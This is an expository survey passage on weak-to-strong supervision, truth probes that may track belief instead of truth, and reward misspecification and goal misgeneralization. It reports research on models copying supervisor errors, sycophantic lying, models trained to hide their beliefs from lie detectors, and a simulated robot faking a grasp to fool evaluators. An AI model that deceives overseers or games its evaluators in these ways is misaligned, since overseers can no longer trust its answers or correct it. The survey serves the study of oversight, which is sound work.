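To find out why some mistakes carry over and others don't, Burns and colleagues built a simpler experiment in which they controlled whether the student could copy its supervisor. They ran a set of science questions through a mid-sized language model and recorded its internal activations, a list of numbers for each question. Each supervisor was a linear classifier (one that adds up weighted inputs) that used only the first part of each list. Each student was a linear classifier that used the whole list, so it could copy any supervisor perfectly by giving the extra numbers a weight of zero. The supervisors learned from 10,000 questions with correct answers and then labelled 13,000 others for the students.

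The students trained on these labels did little better than their supervisors, and agreed with them much more often than the supervisors were right. Agreement was below 100%, probably because the data were limited and the training method slightly penalised large weights.

The team then replaced the supervisors' labels with correct ones and flipped enough of them at random to match the supervisors' error rates. The students could not predict these errors from the question, and they became substantially more accurate than their labels.

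In the last version, the team randomly flipped some labels from a supervisor that used the first 300 numbers. The student was about as accurate as that supervisor had been without the flips. It had filtered out the random errors and kept the systematic ones. By analogy, if a code network's reviewer misses overflows and sometimes hits the wrong key, the network should learn what the reviewer meant to pass, including code with overflows the reviewer missed.

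Li and Cai (2026), in *Accuracy Is Not Value*, prove a general result about such linear students. In their main case, the student inherits all of the supervisor's error that it can represent and filters out the rest. They describe two sets of supervisors with the same average squared error, 5. The student's error is 3 with one set and 6 with the other, depending only on whether the student can represent the largest errors. Developers therefore can't predict what a student will learn if they know only the supervisor's error rate.

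Burns and colleagues reached a similar conclusion with full language models. They made several sets of labels with the same error rate but with the errors in different places. Student models learned the error pattern quickly when the wrong labels were all on the longest questions, but often kept improving throughout training when the errors were random.

Another experiment made imitation trivial by adding the supervisor's verdict to the question, as the remark "I think this is correct" or "I think this is incorrect". Ordinary fine-tuning then recovered about 0.2% of the gap, compared with roughly 20% without the remark. The confidence term, which had recovered about 80%, now recovered less than 5%. The students seem to have resisted their supervisors' mistakes largely because those mistakes were hard to predict. This is worrying for human feedback, because language models learn from huge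 amounts of human writing and may be very good at predicting what a person will believe.

### What later work found

Burns and colleagues explained the students' gains as elicitation, meaning that the supervisor's labels draw out knowledge the student already has. In *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight*, Goel, Strüber and colleagues (2025) tested whether the supervisor also contributes knowledge. They used 12 pairs of small open models and 15 of the same language tasks. Before training, they measured how similar each pair's answers were, adjusting for the agreement expected from the models' accuracy alone.

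Students gained more on tasks where they differed more from their supervisors, with a correlation of −0.85 between similarity and gain. Differences in accuracy explained much of this correlation, which shrank to −0.35 but remained statistically significant when Goel and colleagues controlled for the accuracy gap between supervisor and student. They do not claim that dissimilarity causes the gain, because they could not make two models less similar without also changing their abilities. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization via Bregman Bias-Variance Decomposition* (Xu, Yao and colleagues, 2025) also links the two in theory, showing that a student's expected advantage over its teacher depends on how far their predictions differ.

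Goel and colleagues also divided the test questions by which model answered them correctly. On questions that the supervisor got wrong but the strong model could answer after training on correct labels, the student was right 71.9% of the time, so it ignored most of the supervisor's mistakes but repeated more than a quarter of them. On questions where only the supervisor was right, the student was right 42.2% of the time, so it had also gained some knowledge from the supervisor. The student had only its prior knowledge to distinguish correct labels from incorrect ones.

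The same paper also reports that, among 130 language models, the more capable ones made more similar mistakes. This matters for developers who replace human evaluators with AI, because a supervisor model and a student model can't correct each other's mistakes when they make the same ones.

### Why students copy only some errors

These results don't contradict Friedl and colleagues' Theorem 5.1, under which learnable errors produce an evaluation simulator. The theorem applies only to an agent that has found the best policy for matching its evaluator, and these students had not found such a policy, since their loss went up each time they gave a correct answer that contradicted the label. Burns and colleagues expect that with unlimited data, ordinary fine-tuning would produce perfect imitation and recover none of the gap.

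Students fall short of this for several reasons. *An Active-Bottleneck Mechanism for Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) notes that in earlier theories the student had more capacity than the teacher, was regularised more heavily (penalised more for complicated solutions) or stopped training early. Extra capacity often comes with better prior knowledge, which can make correct answers quicker to learn than the teacher's peculiar mistakes.

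Somerstep, Maia Polo and colleagues (2024), in *A Transfer Learning Framework for Weak to Strong Generalization*, calculate what prior knowledge can achieve in a simple statistical model. Their student fits the supervisor's labels while a penalty of strength η holds it close to its original state. If the supervisor's answers are systematically off, the student's expected squared error is at least

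(1/(1 + η))² × (supervisor's bias)² + (η/(1 + η))² × (student's original bias)².

With no penalty (η = 0), the student inherits all of the supervisor's bias. With a very strong penalty, it keeps its own original bias. At η = 1, the bound includes a quarter of each squared bias. Holding a student close to its prior knowledge therefore replaces the supervisor's errors with the student's own, which helps only if the student started closer to the truth. If the supervisor is noisy but unbiased, the student can avoid systematic error by fitting the labels without a penalty.

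Somerstep and colleagues propose having the strong model rewrite the labels before training on them. In their example, a weak model answers questions in the style of a pirate and wrongly names John Wayne as the actor who played Billy the Kid in *The Left Handed Gun*. GPT-3.5, after seeing other pirate answers in its prompt, kept the style but drew on its own knowledge to name the correct actor, Paul Newman. The method works when the strong model can separate what the labels are meant to teach from their errors. *Limitations of refinement methods for weak to strong generalization* (2025) examines three strategies in a similar framework and finds that each fails to meet its criteria for success.

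### Errors closer to human ones

A small language model makes mistakes because it lacks capacity, whereas a person's mistakes may come from haste, misplaced trust or a political outlook. Results about the first kind of mistake may not apply to the second. Burns and colleagues accept this, and suspect that copying will be a bigger problem with human supervisors than in their experiments.

*Iterative Label Refinement Matters More than Preference Optimization under Weak Supervision* (Ye, Laidlaw and Steinhardt, 2025) used unreliable example answers, and unreliable comparisons between answers, from people working under time limits as well as from small models. Fine-tuning a model on the example answers still helped somewhat. Training it further on the comparisons, with a common method for learning from human preferences, brought no more improvement. Time pressure is a realistic source of error,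 but it differs from ignorance, because a reviewer who has never heard of integer overflow will miss it however long they look.

Other researchers deliberately introduce a systematic error. In a second experiment, *Evaluation-Conditioned Training* trained a language model on articles with political slants ranging from strongly progressive to strongly conservative. The model treated opposing sides even-handedly on 82.0% of the test topics before this training and 49.8% afterwards. When each training example also described the slant, and the test prompts asked for an unbiased article, the figure was 64.8%. The scoring model came from the same family as the model that wrote the training articles, which may have affected these numbers.

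This is clearer evidence of learned bias than the experiment that rewarded a model for agreeing with users' sums. That model already endorsed 47.4% of wrong answers before training, and ordinary training on the flawed reward barely changed the rate.

*Stable but Wrong* (2026) reports a similar test with school mathematics problems. A fixed rule assigned wrong answers to one group of problems, while all other labels were correct. During training, the loss fell and levelled off, but the model's true accuracy on the affected group declined. A developer watching only the loss would have thought training was going well.

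Models can tolerate a surprising number of less regular errors. *When Can LLMs Learn to Reason with Weak Supervision?* (2026) rewarded models for matching an answer key, after replacing some answers in the key with the model's own most common wrong answer. Making up to 30% of the answers wrong did little harm in most settings. Qwen models kept improving in mathematics and science with as many as 70% wrong, but Llama models, and Qwen models on graph problems, got worse at 50%.

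The researchers chose at random which problems to give wrong answers, so the model could probably already solve many of them. *SIMIT* (2026) argues that errors do more damage on problems a model already gets wrong, because training then reinforces its existing failures. Human evaluators may well fail on the same difficult cases as language models, and random replacement would then underestimate the harm.

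### What remains inside the network

All these experiments score outputs, so they don't show what a feature represents or whether a mistake copied from the labels comes only from the readout. To investigate this, researchers often use a probe, a small classifier trained to read a property from a network's activations.

Burns and colleagues trained probes on correct labels for some of their language tasks. Probes on the original large model were right 72% of the time. After the model was fine-tuned on a weak supervisor's flawed labels, new probes reached 78%, close to the 82% achieved by fine-tuning the whole model on correct labels. The new probes were also more accurate than the fine-tuned model's own answers. Training on partly false labels therefore made the correct answers easier to read from the model's activations, even though its outputs repeated some of the supervisor's errors. Developers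 can't directly use this method where they lack correct labels, because the probes must be trained on them.

Du, Mondorf and colleagues (2025), in *Reason to Rote*, tracked a similar split during training. They trained a small transformer on 40,000 four-digit additions, 5% of which had random wrong answers, and looked at the first digit of each answer. After about 4,000 training steps, the model gave the correct first digit for nearly all the sums with wrong labels. It memorised the wrong digits only later. Even then, reading out an earlier layer gave the correct digit about half the time and the memorised digit only about 10% of the time. By the final layer, the memorised digit had almost completely replaced the correct one.

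In a second task, the model answered questions such as "Who is the crush of the mentor of Adam?" When Du and colleagues removed the information about the mentor from its activations, the model became worse both at giving right answers and at recalling the wrong answers it had memorised. Its recall of the wrong answers therefore depended partly on the reasoning that leads to the right ones, although it could have memorised them without working out who the mentor was.

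How much flawed labels affect the hidden layers also depends on the network's size. In *The Effect of Label Noise on the Information Content of Neural Representations*, Umar, Nando Tezoh and colleagues (2025) trained image classifiers of many sizes, some on correct labels and others on partly random ones. They compared hidden layers by checking whether images that were close neighbours in one network were also neighbours in another. If layer A predicts the neighbours in layer B better than B predicts those in A, A is more informative.

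In small networks, the flawed labels produced slightly more informative hidden layers, perhaps because the noise kept the networks from settling on poor solutions. In networks with more parameters than training examples, correct labels produced more informative hidden layers, but the difference shrank as the networks grew and almost disappeared in the largest ones. The largest networks trained on flawed labels still made more errors on new images than those trained on correct labels. They lost information mainly between the last hidden layer and the output.

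This suggests that random errors mostly damage the readout of a large network. The result is weaker evidence that the hidden layers represent the correct categories. A wide enough layer preserves a lot of information about its input even if its weights are random, so a new readout could recover the categories whether or not training had produced features for them. However, training on entirely random labels left hidden layers less useful than ones with random weights. The study covered only simple networks and two standard small-image datasets.

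Both of these studies used random errors, but Mallen, Brumley and colleagues (2023) used systematic ones in *Eliciting Latent Knowledge from "Quirky" Language Models*. They fine-tuned 96 models to answer correctly when the name "Alice" appeared in the prompt and to follow a false rule when the name was "Bob". Under Bob's rules, for instance, a sum is true if its first digit is one too high, and a city is in the northern hemisphere if it lies east of Greenwich.

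Mallen and colleagues trained probes only on prompts with Alice's name and then applied them to prompts with Bob's. In Alice's prompts, the correct answer was also the answer the model was about to give, so a probe could have learned either one. Bob's prompts included cases where the two differed. In those cases, probes on the middle layers usually still predicted the correct answer, while the model gave Bob's. Probes on later layers sometimes predicted Bob's answer instead, as expected if the model starts preparing its output there.

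The team scored probes by the chance that a true statement would rank above a false one, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method recovered 89% of the difference in score between untruthful and truthful contexts. In a harder test, the probes were trained only on Alice's easy questions and tested on Bob's hard ones. A probe that followed Bob's labels scored 0.53, and one trained on correct labels in Alice's contexts scored 0.87. The best method scored 0.79, recovering about 75% of the difference. Recovery was somewhat lower when fine-tuning could change all of a model's weights instead of a small added set.

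The quirky models are good evidence that a network can represent the truth while its outputs follow a systematic error. But half of their training task was to answer as Alice, which rewarded them for continuing to represent the truth. The code network is trained only on its reviewer's labels, which don't reward it for distinguishing an overflow from a working program. Bob's errors also follow short rules about digits, words or maps. A network could apply such a rule without representing what anyone believes, so these probes did not have to distinguish the truth from a feature for human opinion.

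## Probing for truth where human belief differs

In the quirky models, researchers had to separate the truth from an invented rule. Human belief is harder to separate from the truth, because the two usually agree and because a language model trained to predict human writing may well represent both. A probe that scores well could therefore be detecting either one.

### What a probe's accuracy shows

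To train a truth probe, researchers collect statements that they know to be true or false and run each one through the network. They record the activations at one layer, usually at the end of the statement, because in most language models the activations at earlier words cannot reflect the words that follow. If *a* is this list of numbers, a linear probe calculates

*p* = σ(*θ* · *a* + *b*),

where *θ* is a list of weights, *b* is a constant and σ squeezes the result into the range from 0 to 1. Training adjusts *θ* and *b* until *p* is close to 1 for true statements and close to 0 for false ones. The network's own weights stay fixed. The finished *θ* is a direction in activation space, and the probe measures how far the activations point along it.

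Yetman explains that researchers keep probes small because a large probe might compute something that the network itself could not. The network's later layers can compute anything a small linear probe can, so a small probe's success shows that the information is present in a form the network could use. The information may still be present when a small probe fails, but in a form the probe cannot extract.

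However, a successful probe does not reveal what the feature represents. The probe is itself a classifier trained on labels, so what it detects can be as unclear as what the code feature represents. Suppose truth and common belief agree on 950 of 1,000 test statements. A probe that tracks belief perfectly will score 95% on truth, while one that tracks truth but makes random mistakes on 6% of the statements will score 94%. Researchers who kept the more accurate probe would therefore keep the one that tracks belief.

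Sometimes the training data contain no cases where the truth and the proxy differ. *The Truth Was Never Gone* (2026) examines probes fitted only on cases where a model complies with instructions about what to answer. Such a probe cannot distinguish the truth from the prescribed answer, even when a linear probe trained on better data could recover the truth.

### Crossing truth with belief

Researchers can separate the two by choosing statements of all four kinds, in equal numbers, so that knowing whether people believe a statement gives no clue to whether it is true. Three possible features would then give different patterns of scores:

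| Statement | True? | Widely believed? | Truth feature | Belief feature | "True or believed" feature |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in France | Yes | Yes | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| The world's largest desert is in Antarctica | Yes | No | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| The Great Wall of China is visible from the Moon | No | Yes | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| Paris is in Japan | No | No | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Let *s* be the average score in a cell, with T or F for true or false and B or D for believed or disbelieved. The effect of truth on the score, with belief held constant, is

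½ [(*s*TB − *s*FB) + (*s*TD − *s*FD)],

and the effect of belief, with truth held constant, is

½ [(*s*TB − *s*TD) + (*s*FB − *s*FD)].

A truth feature has a truth effect of 1 and a belief effect of 0, and a belief feature has the reverse. A "true or believed" feature has ½ for both effects, but so does a direction that averages truth and belief. These two differ only on statements that are true but not believed, or believed but false, where the "true or believed" feature scores 1 and the average scores ½. Researchers therefore need to report the scores for all four combinations of truth and belief as well as the two effects.

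A feature that represents truth may still give the statement about Antarctic deserts a low score if the model never learned that fact. *Stress-Testing LLM Lie Detectors* (2026) addresses this by first asking the model each question five times in its normal role as a helpful assistant, and keeping only the questions that the model answers correctly and consistently. It then tests whether probes recover those answers while the model plays a character who denies them.

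The last step is to change the network's activity along the direction and see how its behaviour changes. Yetman gives the example of Othello-GPT, a language model that predicts moves in the board game Othello. A linear probe could read from its activations whether each square was empty, "mine" or "yours". When researchers shifted the activations so that a square changed from "yours" to "mine", the model predicted moves that suited the altered board. The model was therefore using the information the probe had found.

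### Failures on negated statements

An early test of truth probes used logic instead of popular belief. In *Still No Lie Detector for Language Models*, Levinstein and Herrmann (2023) trained probes on a 33-billion-parameter Llama model, using true and false statements about animals, cities, companies, chemical elements, inventions and scientific facts. They tested each probe on a topic left out of its training data. On scientific facts, a probe on the final layer classified 82.6% of statements correctly.

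Levinstein and Herrmann then negated some of the statements, so that "the earth orbits the sun" became "the earth doesn't orbit the sun". Accuracy fell to 40.8%, below chance. A probe that ignored the word "not" would have scored about 17%, so the probe was probably relying on something more complicated. Adding the original scientific statements and 550 negated statements about companies to the training data raised accuracy only to 52.6%. They concluded that the probes were probably detecting some other property that matched truth in the training statements.

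Yetman replies that this is a reason for caution but not for abandoning probes. A successful probe still shows that the activations carry information about truth, even if indirectly, through something correlated with it. Similarly, cells in the primary visual cortex respond most directly to patterns on the retina, yet the brain uses them to learn about objects. This reply defends the claim that the information is present, but it doesn't solve the distal-content problem, because a feature that represents human belief also carries a great deal of information about truth.

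Later probes worked better on logically complex statements. *Probing the Geometry of Truth* (2025) reports that probes trained on simple statements also worked on statements joined by "and" or "or". But such logical tests cannot rule out that a probe detects what people believe rather than what is true, because negating a statement reverses belief as well as truth. For example, someone who believes that the Great Wall is visible from the Moon will also reject the statement that it isn't.

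### Consistency as a substitute for labels

The same difficulty affects methods that use logical consistency to find truth without labels. The best known is contrast-consistent search (CCS), which Burns, Ye and colleagues (2022) introduced in *Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* to avoid training on flawed human judgments.

CCS turns each question into a pair of statements, such as "Are cats mammals? Yes" and "Are cats mammals? No". It subtracts the average activations for all the "Yes" statements from each "Yes" statement, and does the same for "No", so that the probe does not merely read the last word. It then trains a linear probe to give the two statements probabilities *p*⁺ and *p*⁻ that minimise

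[*p*⁺ − (1 − *p*⁻)]² + min(*p*⁺, *p*⁻)².

The first term is zero when the probabilities add up to 1. A probe that always outputs 0.5 would meet this condition, so the second term adds a penalty unless one of the probabilities is close to zero. For example, probabilities of 0.9 and 0.2 give a loss of 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.05, while two probabilities of 0.5 give a loss of 0.25.

CCS was right 71.2% of the time on average across five models and ten sets of questions, compared with 67.2% for the models' own answers and 83.7% for probes trained on correct labels. Burns and colleagues also tested prompts that began with wrongly answered questions. These prompts lowered one model's own accuracy from 80.4% to 70.9%, but did not lower the accuracy of CCS on that model. The model's activations apparently still carried the right answers when its outputs were wrong.

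Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2023), in *Challenges with unsupervised LLM knowledge discovery*, proved that the loss itself does not favour truth. Take any yes-or-no property of a question and call it *h*, with a value of 0 or 1. It could be whether the answer is yes, whether most people think it is, or whether the question has an even number of letters. A probe that sets *p*⁺ = *h* and *p*⁻ = 1 − *h* has a loss of

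[*h* − *h*]² + min(*h*, 1 − *h*)² = 0,

which is the lowest possible. The theorem does not show that training will find such a probe, or that a linear probe can express every property. It does show that if CCS finds truth, the explanation must lie in which properties stand out in the network's activations.

Experiments with Chinchilla, a model with 70 billion parameters, showed that unsupervised probes can pick up a prominent feature other than the correct answer. When the researchers added "Banana" or "Shed" at random to the end of movie reviews, the probes often detected which word had been added, and their accuracy on whether the review was positive fell to chance. In a more realistic test, the prompt described a character named Alice as an expert and stated her opinion of each review, which was chosen at random and so was independent of the correct answer. The probes predicted Alice's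 opinion instead of the correct answer.

Farquhar and colleagues acknowledge that the probes might not have been detecting Alice's opinion, which was itself a proxy for the review's actual sentiment. The prompt stated that Alice thought the review was positive or negative, and each statement in the pair then ended with one of those words. A probe that detected whether the two words matched would have given the same results.

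In a further experiment, the prompt showed Alice sorting texts by topic and always giving the wrong answer for texts about companies. Almost half of the CCS probes predicted Alice's wrong answer for such texts, although they differed from the other CCS probes only in their random starting weights. Matching words cannot explain this result, because the prompt did not include Alice's opinion on the final text. Other unsupervised methods mostly predicted the correct topic.

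Farquhar and colleagues doubt that stricter logical requirements could exclude features that represent people's beliefs, because those beliefs are also fairly consistent. Burns had suggested that a model would contain only a few features that behave like truth, so researchers could list them and work out which one represented the model's own knowledge. Farquhar and colleagues reply that a model trained on internet text would benefit from representing the beliefs of many political groups, cultures and famous people, so the list could be long.

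### When the wanted property stands out

A more recent method applies a similar idea to whole sets of labels. Wen, Ankner and colleagues (2025), in *Unsupervised Elicitation of Language Models*, developed internal coherence maximization, which searches for labels that fit together according to a pretrained model. Each candidate set receives a score:

α × (how well the model can predict each label from all the others) − (number of logical contradictions),

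where α sets the balance between the two. The first part favours labels that follow a single concept the model already has. The second excludes trivial solutions, such as marking every answer "true". The search begins with a few random labels, adds or revises one at a time, and usually keeps changes that raise the score.

The method did especially well on a task people find hard. Given two blog posts, one by a man and one by a woman, it had to pick the one by the man. Human labellers were right 60% of the time and the method was right 80% of the time, which matched the accuracy of training on correct labels. The method was evidently not just reproducing what human labellers would say.

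Wen and colleagues also designed a task on which they expected the method to fail. They imagined a user who prefers any poem that mentions the sun, but asked the model only which of two poems was better. The method did no better than guessing, because nothing about the task made the sun stand out as a measure of quality. Coherence can bring out a concept that is already prominent in the model, but it does not indicate which prominent concept the trainers want, and labels that recorded common misconceptions could also be highly coherent.

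In *Three Concrete Challenges and Two Hopes for the Safety of Unsupervised Elicitation*, Canavan, Shrivastava and colleagues (2026) tested what happens when another property stands out more than truth. They gave an 8-billion-parameter Llama model school mathematics problems, each with one correct and one incorrect solution. In each experiment, they added one irrelevant feature to a randomly chosen solution. A professor might agree with its answer, or it might have extra punctuation or be written in the past or future tense. The methods they tested included unsupervised probes, prompting, and probes trained on easier problems with correct labels.

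| Feature added at random | Effect on accuracy for most methods |
|---|---|
| A professor's agreement | Fell by more than 10 percentage points |
| Extra punctuation | Stayed within 5 points |
| Past or future tense | Stayed within 2 points |

The feature closest to human belief was therefore the most harmful. Because the professor was equally likely to endorse the right or wrong solution, a method that detected only correctness would have performed no worse.

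A second test used statements from the fact-checking site PolitiFact, labeled for factual accuracy and political leaning, which were uncorrelated. When the prompt asked whether a statement was left-wing, every method's answers matched political leaning better than accuracy. When the prompt asked whether the statement was factually correct, the same was true of nearly every method, including one that uses less compute than internal coherence maximization and produces labels about as accurate. The only exceptions were combinations of probes.

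Canavan and colleagues tried two remedies, one of which was to combine probes. They took 128 or 256 directions, either random or those along which the activations varied most, hoping that at least some would track truth. They weighted each probe by its agreement with the others or by how well it did on easy problems with known answers. Weighting by agreement has the same weakness as the ELK prize entries that selected reporters whose answers matched, because most of the probes may be tracking the same proxy.

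The other remedy was to train a single probe with both the CCS loss on the hard problems and an ordinary loss on easy labelled problems, such as which of two numbers is larger. The easy labels were meant to exclude irrelevant properties, and the CCS loss was meant to fit the probe to the actual task. Both remedies helped sometimes, but not reliably. Canavan and colleagues also tried an earlier method from *Cluster-norm for Unsupervised Probing of Knowledge* (2024), which groups similar activations and normalises each group separately. It did not noticeably improve accuracy when the professor's opinion was present.

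These results come from fairly small models and from methods with few or no relevant labels. They do not show that the models lacked a truth feature. On the mathematics problems, the activations could have represented both correctness and the professor's opinion, with the opinion easier to find.

### One truth direction or several

If researchers have good labels, they can test whether a model has one general truth feature or a separate one for each subject. In *The Truthfulness Spectrum Hypothesis*, Ying, Ravfogel and colleagues (2026) trained probes on Llama 3.3 70B with five kinds of statement: those true or false by definition, and those about empirical facts, logic, fiction or ethics. They used the same kind of ranking score as the quirky-model experiments, with 0.5 for guessing and 1 for a perfect ranking. Probes trained on any one kind of statement worked well on the others.

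The probes did much worse on two kinds of lie that involve a listener's beliefs. To test for "sycophantic lying", the team asked the model science and mathematics questions, then asked again with a note from a user who claimed expertise and preferred a particular answer. Switching to the user's answer counted as a lie. The probes scored about 0.55 on these lies. The gap between this score and their scores on other kinds of truth was smaller in the models before they were trained as chatbots.

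For the other kind, the researchers prompted the model to pretend to be a dishonest person, so a listener would expect false statements. They therefore labeled true statements as lies. A probe that tracked literal truth should have scored close to 0 on these reversed labels, and one that tracked what the listener expected should have scored close to 1. The scores were again close to 0.55, so the probes did not cleanly track either property.

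Ying and colleagues trained a probe on all the datasets together and found a general truth direction that was between 85% and 100% accurate, depending on the dataset. They then removed that direction from the activations and repeated the process. After removing several general and partly shared directions, they could still find directions that worked on one kind of truth but were close to chance on the rest. They conclude that general and specific truth directions coexist.

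A probe trained on varied enough data could find a general direction by adding up several specific features, even if the model has no single general feature. Ying and colleagues suggest this possibility based on the results of their interventions.

They shifted the activations of a smaller Llama model along each direction while it answered 1,024 factual questions, and compared the probability of the correct answer with that of a wrong answer of the same type. On average, the specific directions raised the correct answer's probability relative to the wrong answer's by about 5%, and the general direction lowered it by about 7%. The shifts mostly changed the model's confidence in answers it already favoured. The results also depended on the test, since factual questions suit directions from factual data, and the general direction also reflected sycophancy. Even so, a direction that predicts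 truth across many subjects may contribute little to the model's truthful answers.

### Beliefs from the past

Historical beliefs make it possible to cross truth with belief on purpose. Sturgeon, Africa and Black (2026), in *When Role-playing, Do Models Believe What They Say?*, had models play 15 characters from the past, including Charles Darwin. For each character they wrote 120 statements in each of several categories, four of which form a crossed design:

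| | The character would accept it | The character would reject it |
|---|---|---|
| True today | True and accepted in that era | True but rejected in that era |
| False today | False but accepted in that era | False and rejected in that era |

One statement in the lower left cell for Darwin is that a "luminiferous aether" carries light waves. The main comparison was between the two lower cells, where all the statements are false and the topics match, so only the character's opinion differs.

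The researchers trained truth probes on ordinary modern statements and set the scale so that false statements averaged 0 and true ones 1. After they fine-tuned Llama 3.3 70B to speak as the characters, statements that were true both then and now scored 0.86. Falsehoods that the character would have accepted scored 0.43, only 0.05 more than before the fine-tuning, even though the model had learned to assert them.

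The character's beliefs still had some effect on the probe. Playing a character lowered the probe's scores for false statements in general, but less so for falsehoods that the character would have accepted. This held for all 15 characters, whether the model was fine-tuned or only prompted.

The model's behaviour was consistent with this. The researchers had the model state a claim in character and then challenged it by saying that many experts disagreed. The fine-tuned model defended 64.9% of the statements that were true and accepted in the character's era, but only 14.2% of the falsehoods the character would have accepted. It often backed down while staying in character. A statement's truth score also weakly predicted whether the model would defend it (correlation 0.21).

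Deeper training had larger effects. After a longer procedure for instilling a character, the model defended 62% of the period falsehoods, and their truth scores rose by 0.12. When the researchers trained a model on a narrow set of harmful examples that made it misbehave more widely, the scores for claims that denied or excused historical atrocities rose by 0.28. The scores may have risen because the model came to misrepresent these claims as true, or because the content of the direction changed.

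Sturgeon and colleagues also trained a probe to separate the two kinds of falsehood. Since both kinds are false, this "endorsement" probe had to use something other than truth, such as whether the character would accept the claim. Its direction was almost perpendicular to the truth direction, with a cosine of −0.003 (0 means perpendicular, and 1 means the same direction). The truth probe was therefore not just detecting what the character would say.

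This is weaker evidence for two separate features than it may seem. The activations of Llama 3.3 70B have 8,192 dimensions, and two random directions in a space that large usually have a cosine within about 0.02 of zero. Ying and colleagues also found that ordinary cosines only moderately predicted whether one probe would work on another's data, while a version that gave more weight to directions in which the activations vary predicted this almost perfectly. The endorsement probe may also track whether a claim sounds plausible or old-fashioned. Sturgeon and colleagues similarly note that their truth probe might track coherence or how likely a statement is to appear in text.

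Results for played characters may also not carry over to models that conceal what they believe. Cooney (2026), in *Did you lie?*, tested lie detectors on 13 models trained to hold hidden beliefs, and checked for those beliefs by reading the models' written reasoning. Every detector that used activations did much worse on these models than on models that were only prompted to lie. Cooney concludes that current detectors cannot support confident claims about what a model believes.

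### Which feature the answers use

A single network may well contain both a truth feature and a belief feature. The models in these experiments often carried information about both the correct answer and somebody's opinion, and which one a probe found depended on the probe's training data and on which stood out more. Asking whether a network represents truth or belief is therefore too simple, and anyone relying on the network needs to know which feature it uses to answer.

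Suppose the code network has one feature for correct code and another for code the reviewer would pass. Both are active on an ordinary working program, which the network passes. Researchers could switch off each feature in turn:

| Feature switched off | If the readout uses correctness | If the readout uses approval | If either feature is enough |
|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness | Fail | Pass | Pass |
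| Approval | Pass | Fail | Pass |
| Both | Fail | Fail | Fail |

The last column shows what Yetman calls causal overdetermination. Switching off either feature alone doesn't change the output because the other is enough to produce it, so researchers who tested only the correctness feature would wrongly conclude that the network didn't use it. Such a network would pass programs with overflows because the approval feature is active on them.

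One pattern of activity can also carry information about two properties, so an intervention meant for one may alter both. Yetman describes Harding's (2023) proposal to check for this by running a probe for the second property after the intervention. If researchers switch off the representation of correctness and the approval probe's predictions don't change, they have probably altered only correctness.

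The intervention works on ordinary programs, but researchers need disagreement cases, where correctness and approval differ, to find the two directions. If they had trained both probes on programs where correctness and approval always matched, they could not tell which direction followed which property, because pushing along either one would make the network more likely to pass a program. Correlation on ordinary cases shows only that the activations carry information about a property. Disagreement cases show which candidate property a direction follows, and intervention shows whether the network's answers depend on that direction.

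This is feasible for overflows, because other programmers know about them and can supply correct labels. It is much harder for facts that nobody can check. *The Trilemma of Truth in Large Language Models* (2025) warns that labels chosen by researchers are not a reliable guide to what a model knows, and that a probe can capture the researchers' labelling choices. Like the SmartVault reporter that simulated a more thorough human, a feature for "what the best-informed people believe" would agree with every label the researchers could write.

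## Reward or the rewarded outcome in reinforcement learning

A reinforcement-learning agent's actions can change what its evaluators see and, in some settings, the reward itself, whereas the code network only labels programs that people have written. This gives the distal-content problem practical consequences, because an agent may be able to cause a late event in the causal chain without the earlier ones.

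### A hand that only seemed to grasp

OpenAI's *Learning from human preferences* (2017) describes how researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind trained simulated robots on human judgments instead of a hand-written reward formula. A person watched pairs of short video clips and picked the better one in each pair. A reward model learned to give scores that fitted these choices, and the robot learned to earn high scores. One robot learned to do a backflip from about 900 choices, which took the person less than an hour.

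Another robot was supposed to grasp an object but learned to place its hand between the object and the camera, so that it only appeared to be holding the object. The researchers dealt with this by adding thick white lines to the scene, which helped the evaluators judge depth.

The chain in this case is

hand holds the object → picture shows a grasp → evaluator prefers the clip → reward model gives a high score

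The fake grasp suggests that training had not given the robot the goal of holding the object. It doesn't tell us which of the later links the robot was pursuing, if any. Suppose a more capable agent understood its situation and found faking easier than grasping. Its goal would then show in what it did:

| Goal | Fake a grasp that fools the evaluator? | Fake a grasp that looks right on camera, if the evaluator knows the trick? | Overwrite the score? |
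|---|---|---|---|
| Holding the object | No | No | No |
| A picture of a grasp | Yes | Yes | No |
| The evaluator's approval | Yes | No | No |
| A high score | Yes | No | Yes |

The simulated hand probably did not represent an evaluator or a score. It may not even have represented the picture, since a habit of moving to one spot would have produced the same behaviour.

People also judged whether the agent had succeeded at some tasks. *Deep reinforcement learning from human preferences* (2017) notes that without a known reward function, researchers can assess only qualitatively whether an agent satisfies people's preferences. An assessor watching through the same camera could also have judged the fake grasp a success.

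In this example, the reward was wrong because it reinforced fake grasps. *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks* (2025) calls this goal misspecification and distinguishes it from goal misgeneralization, which can happen even if the reward is right. The two can occur together. Researchers have used games with a correct reward to study misgeneralization alone.

### The coin and the end of the level

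The best-known experiment uses CoinRun, a simple platform game. The agent starts at the left of each level, avoids enemies and obstacles, and earns 10 points if it reaches a coin. Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2021), in *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, trained agents on levels where the coin always lay at the far right, beside a wall. At least three goals earn full reward on such levels, but they lead to different behaviour on others:

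| Goal | Coin at the end, as in training | Coin halfway along | No coin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reach the coin | Runs to the end | Takes the coin | Has nothing to aim for |
| Reach the end | Runs to the end | Runs past the coin | Runs to the end |
| Reach the coin or the end, whichever comes first | Runs to the end | Takes the coin | Runs to the end |

When Langosco's team moved the coin to random places, the agent generally ignored it and ran to the end of the level. This is evidence against both "coin" and "coin or end" as the agent's goal, since an agent with either goal would have taken a coin it met on the way.

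Success rates alone can hide the failure. In *CoinRun* (2023), an agent trained on 100,000 levels got the moved coin in 59.13% of test levels, only slightly more often than a baseline agent (55.50%), and it kept moving right when it had passed the coin. In *Goal Misgeneralization*, Shah, Varma and colleagues (2022) repeated the original experiment and then made the coin invisible. The agent earned almost the same reward, so it had mostly been hitting coins by accident.

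Langosco and colleagues found that placing the coin at random in 2% of the training levels greatly reduced misgeneralization, and that more variation helped further. In the repeated experiment, agents that trained with the coin anywhere in the last fifth of the level learned to find it anywhere. Levels where the coin is not at the end are disagreement cases, because reaching the coin and reaching the end require different actions. Proxies can also persist despite more variation, as in a maze game where a mouse had to reach a piece of cheese near the top right corner. The mouse kept relying on location until the cheese's possible positions covered quite a large region.

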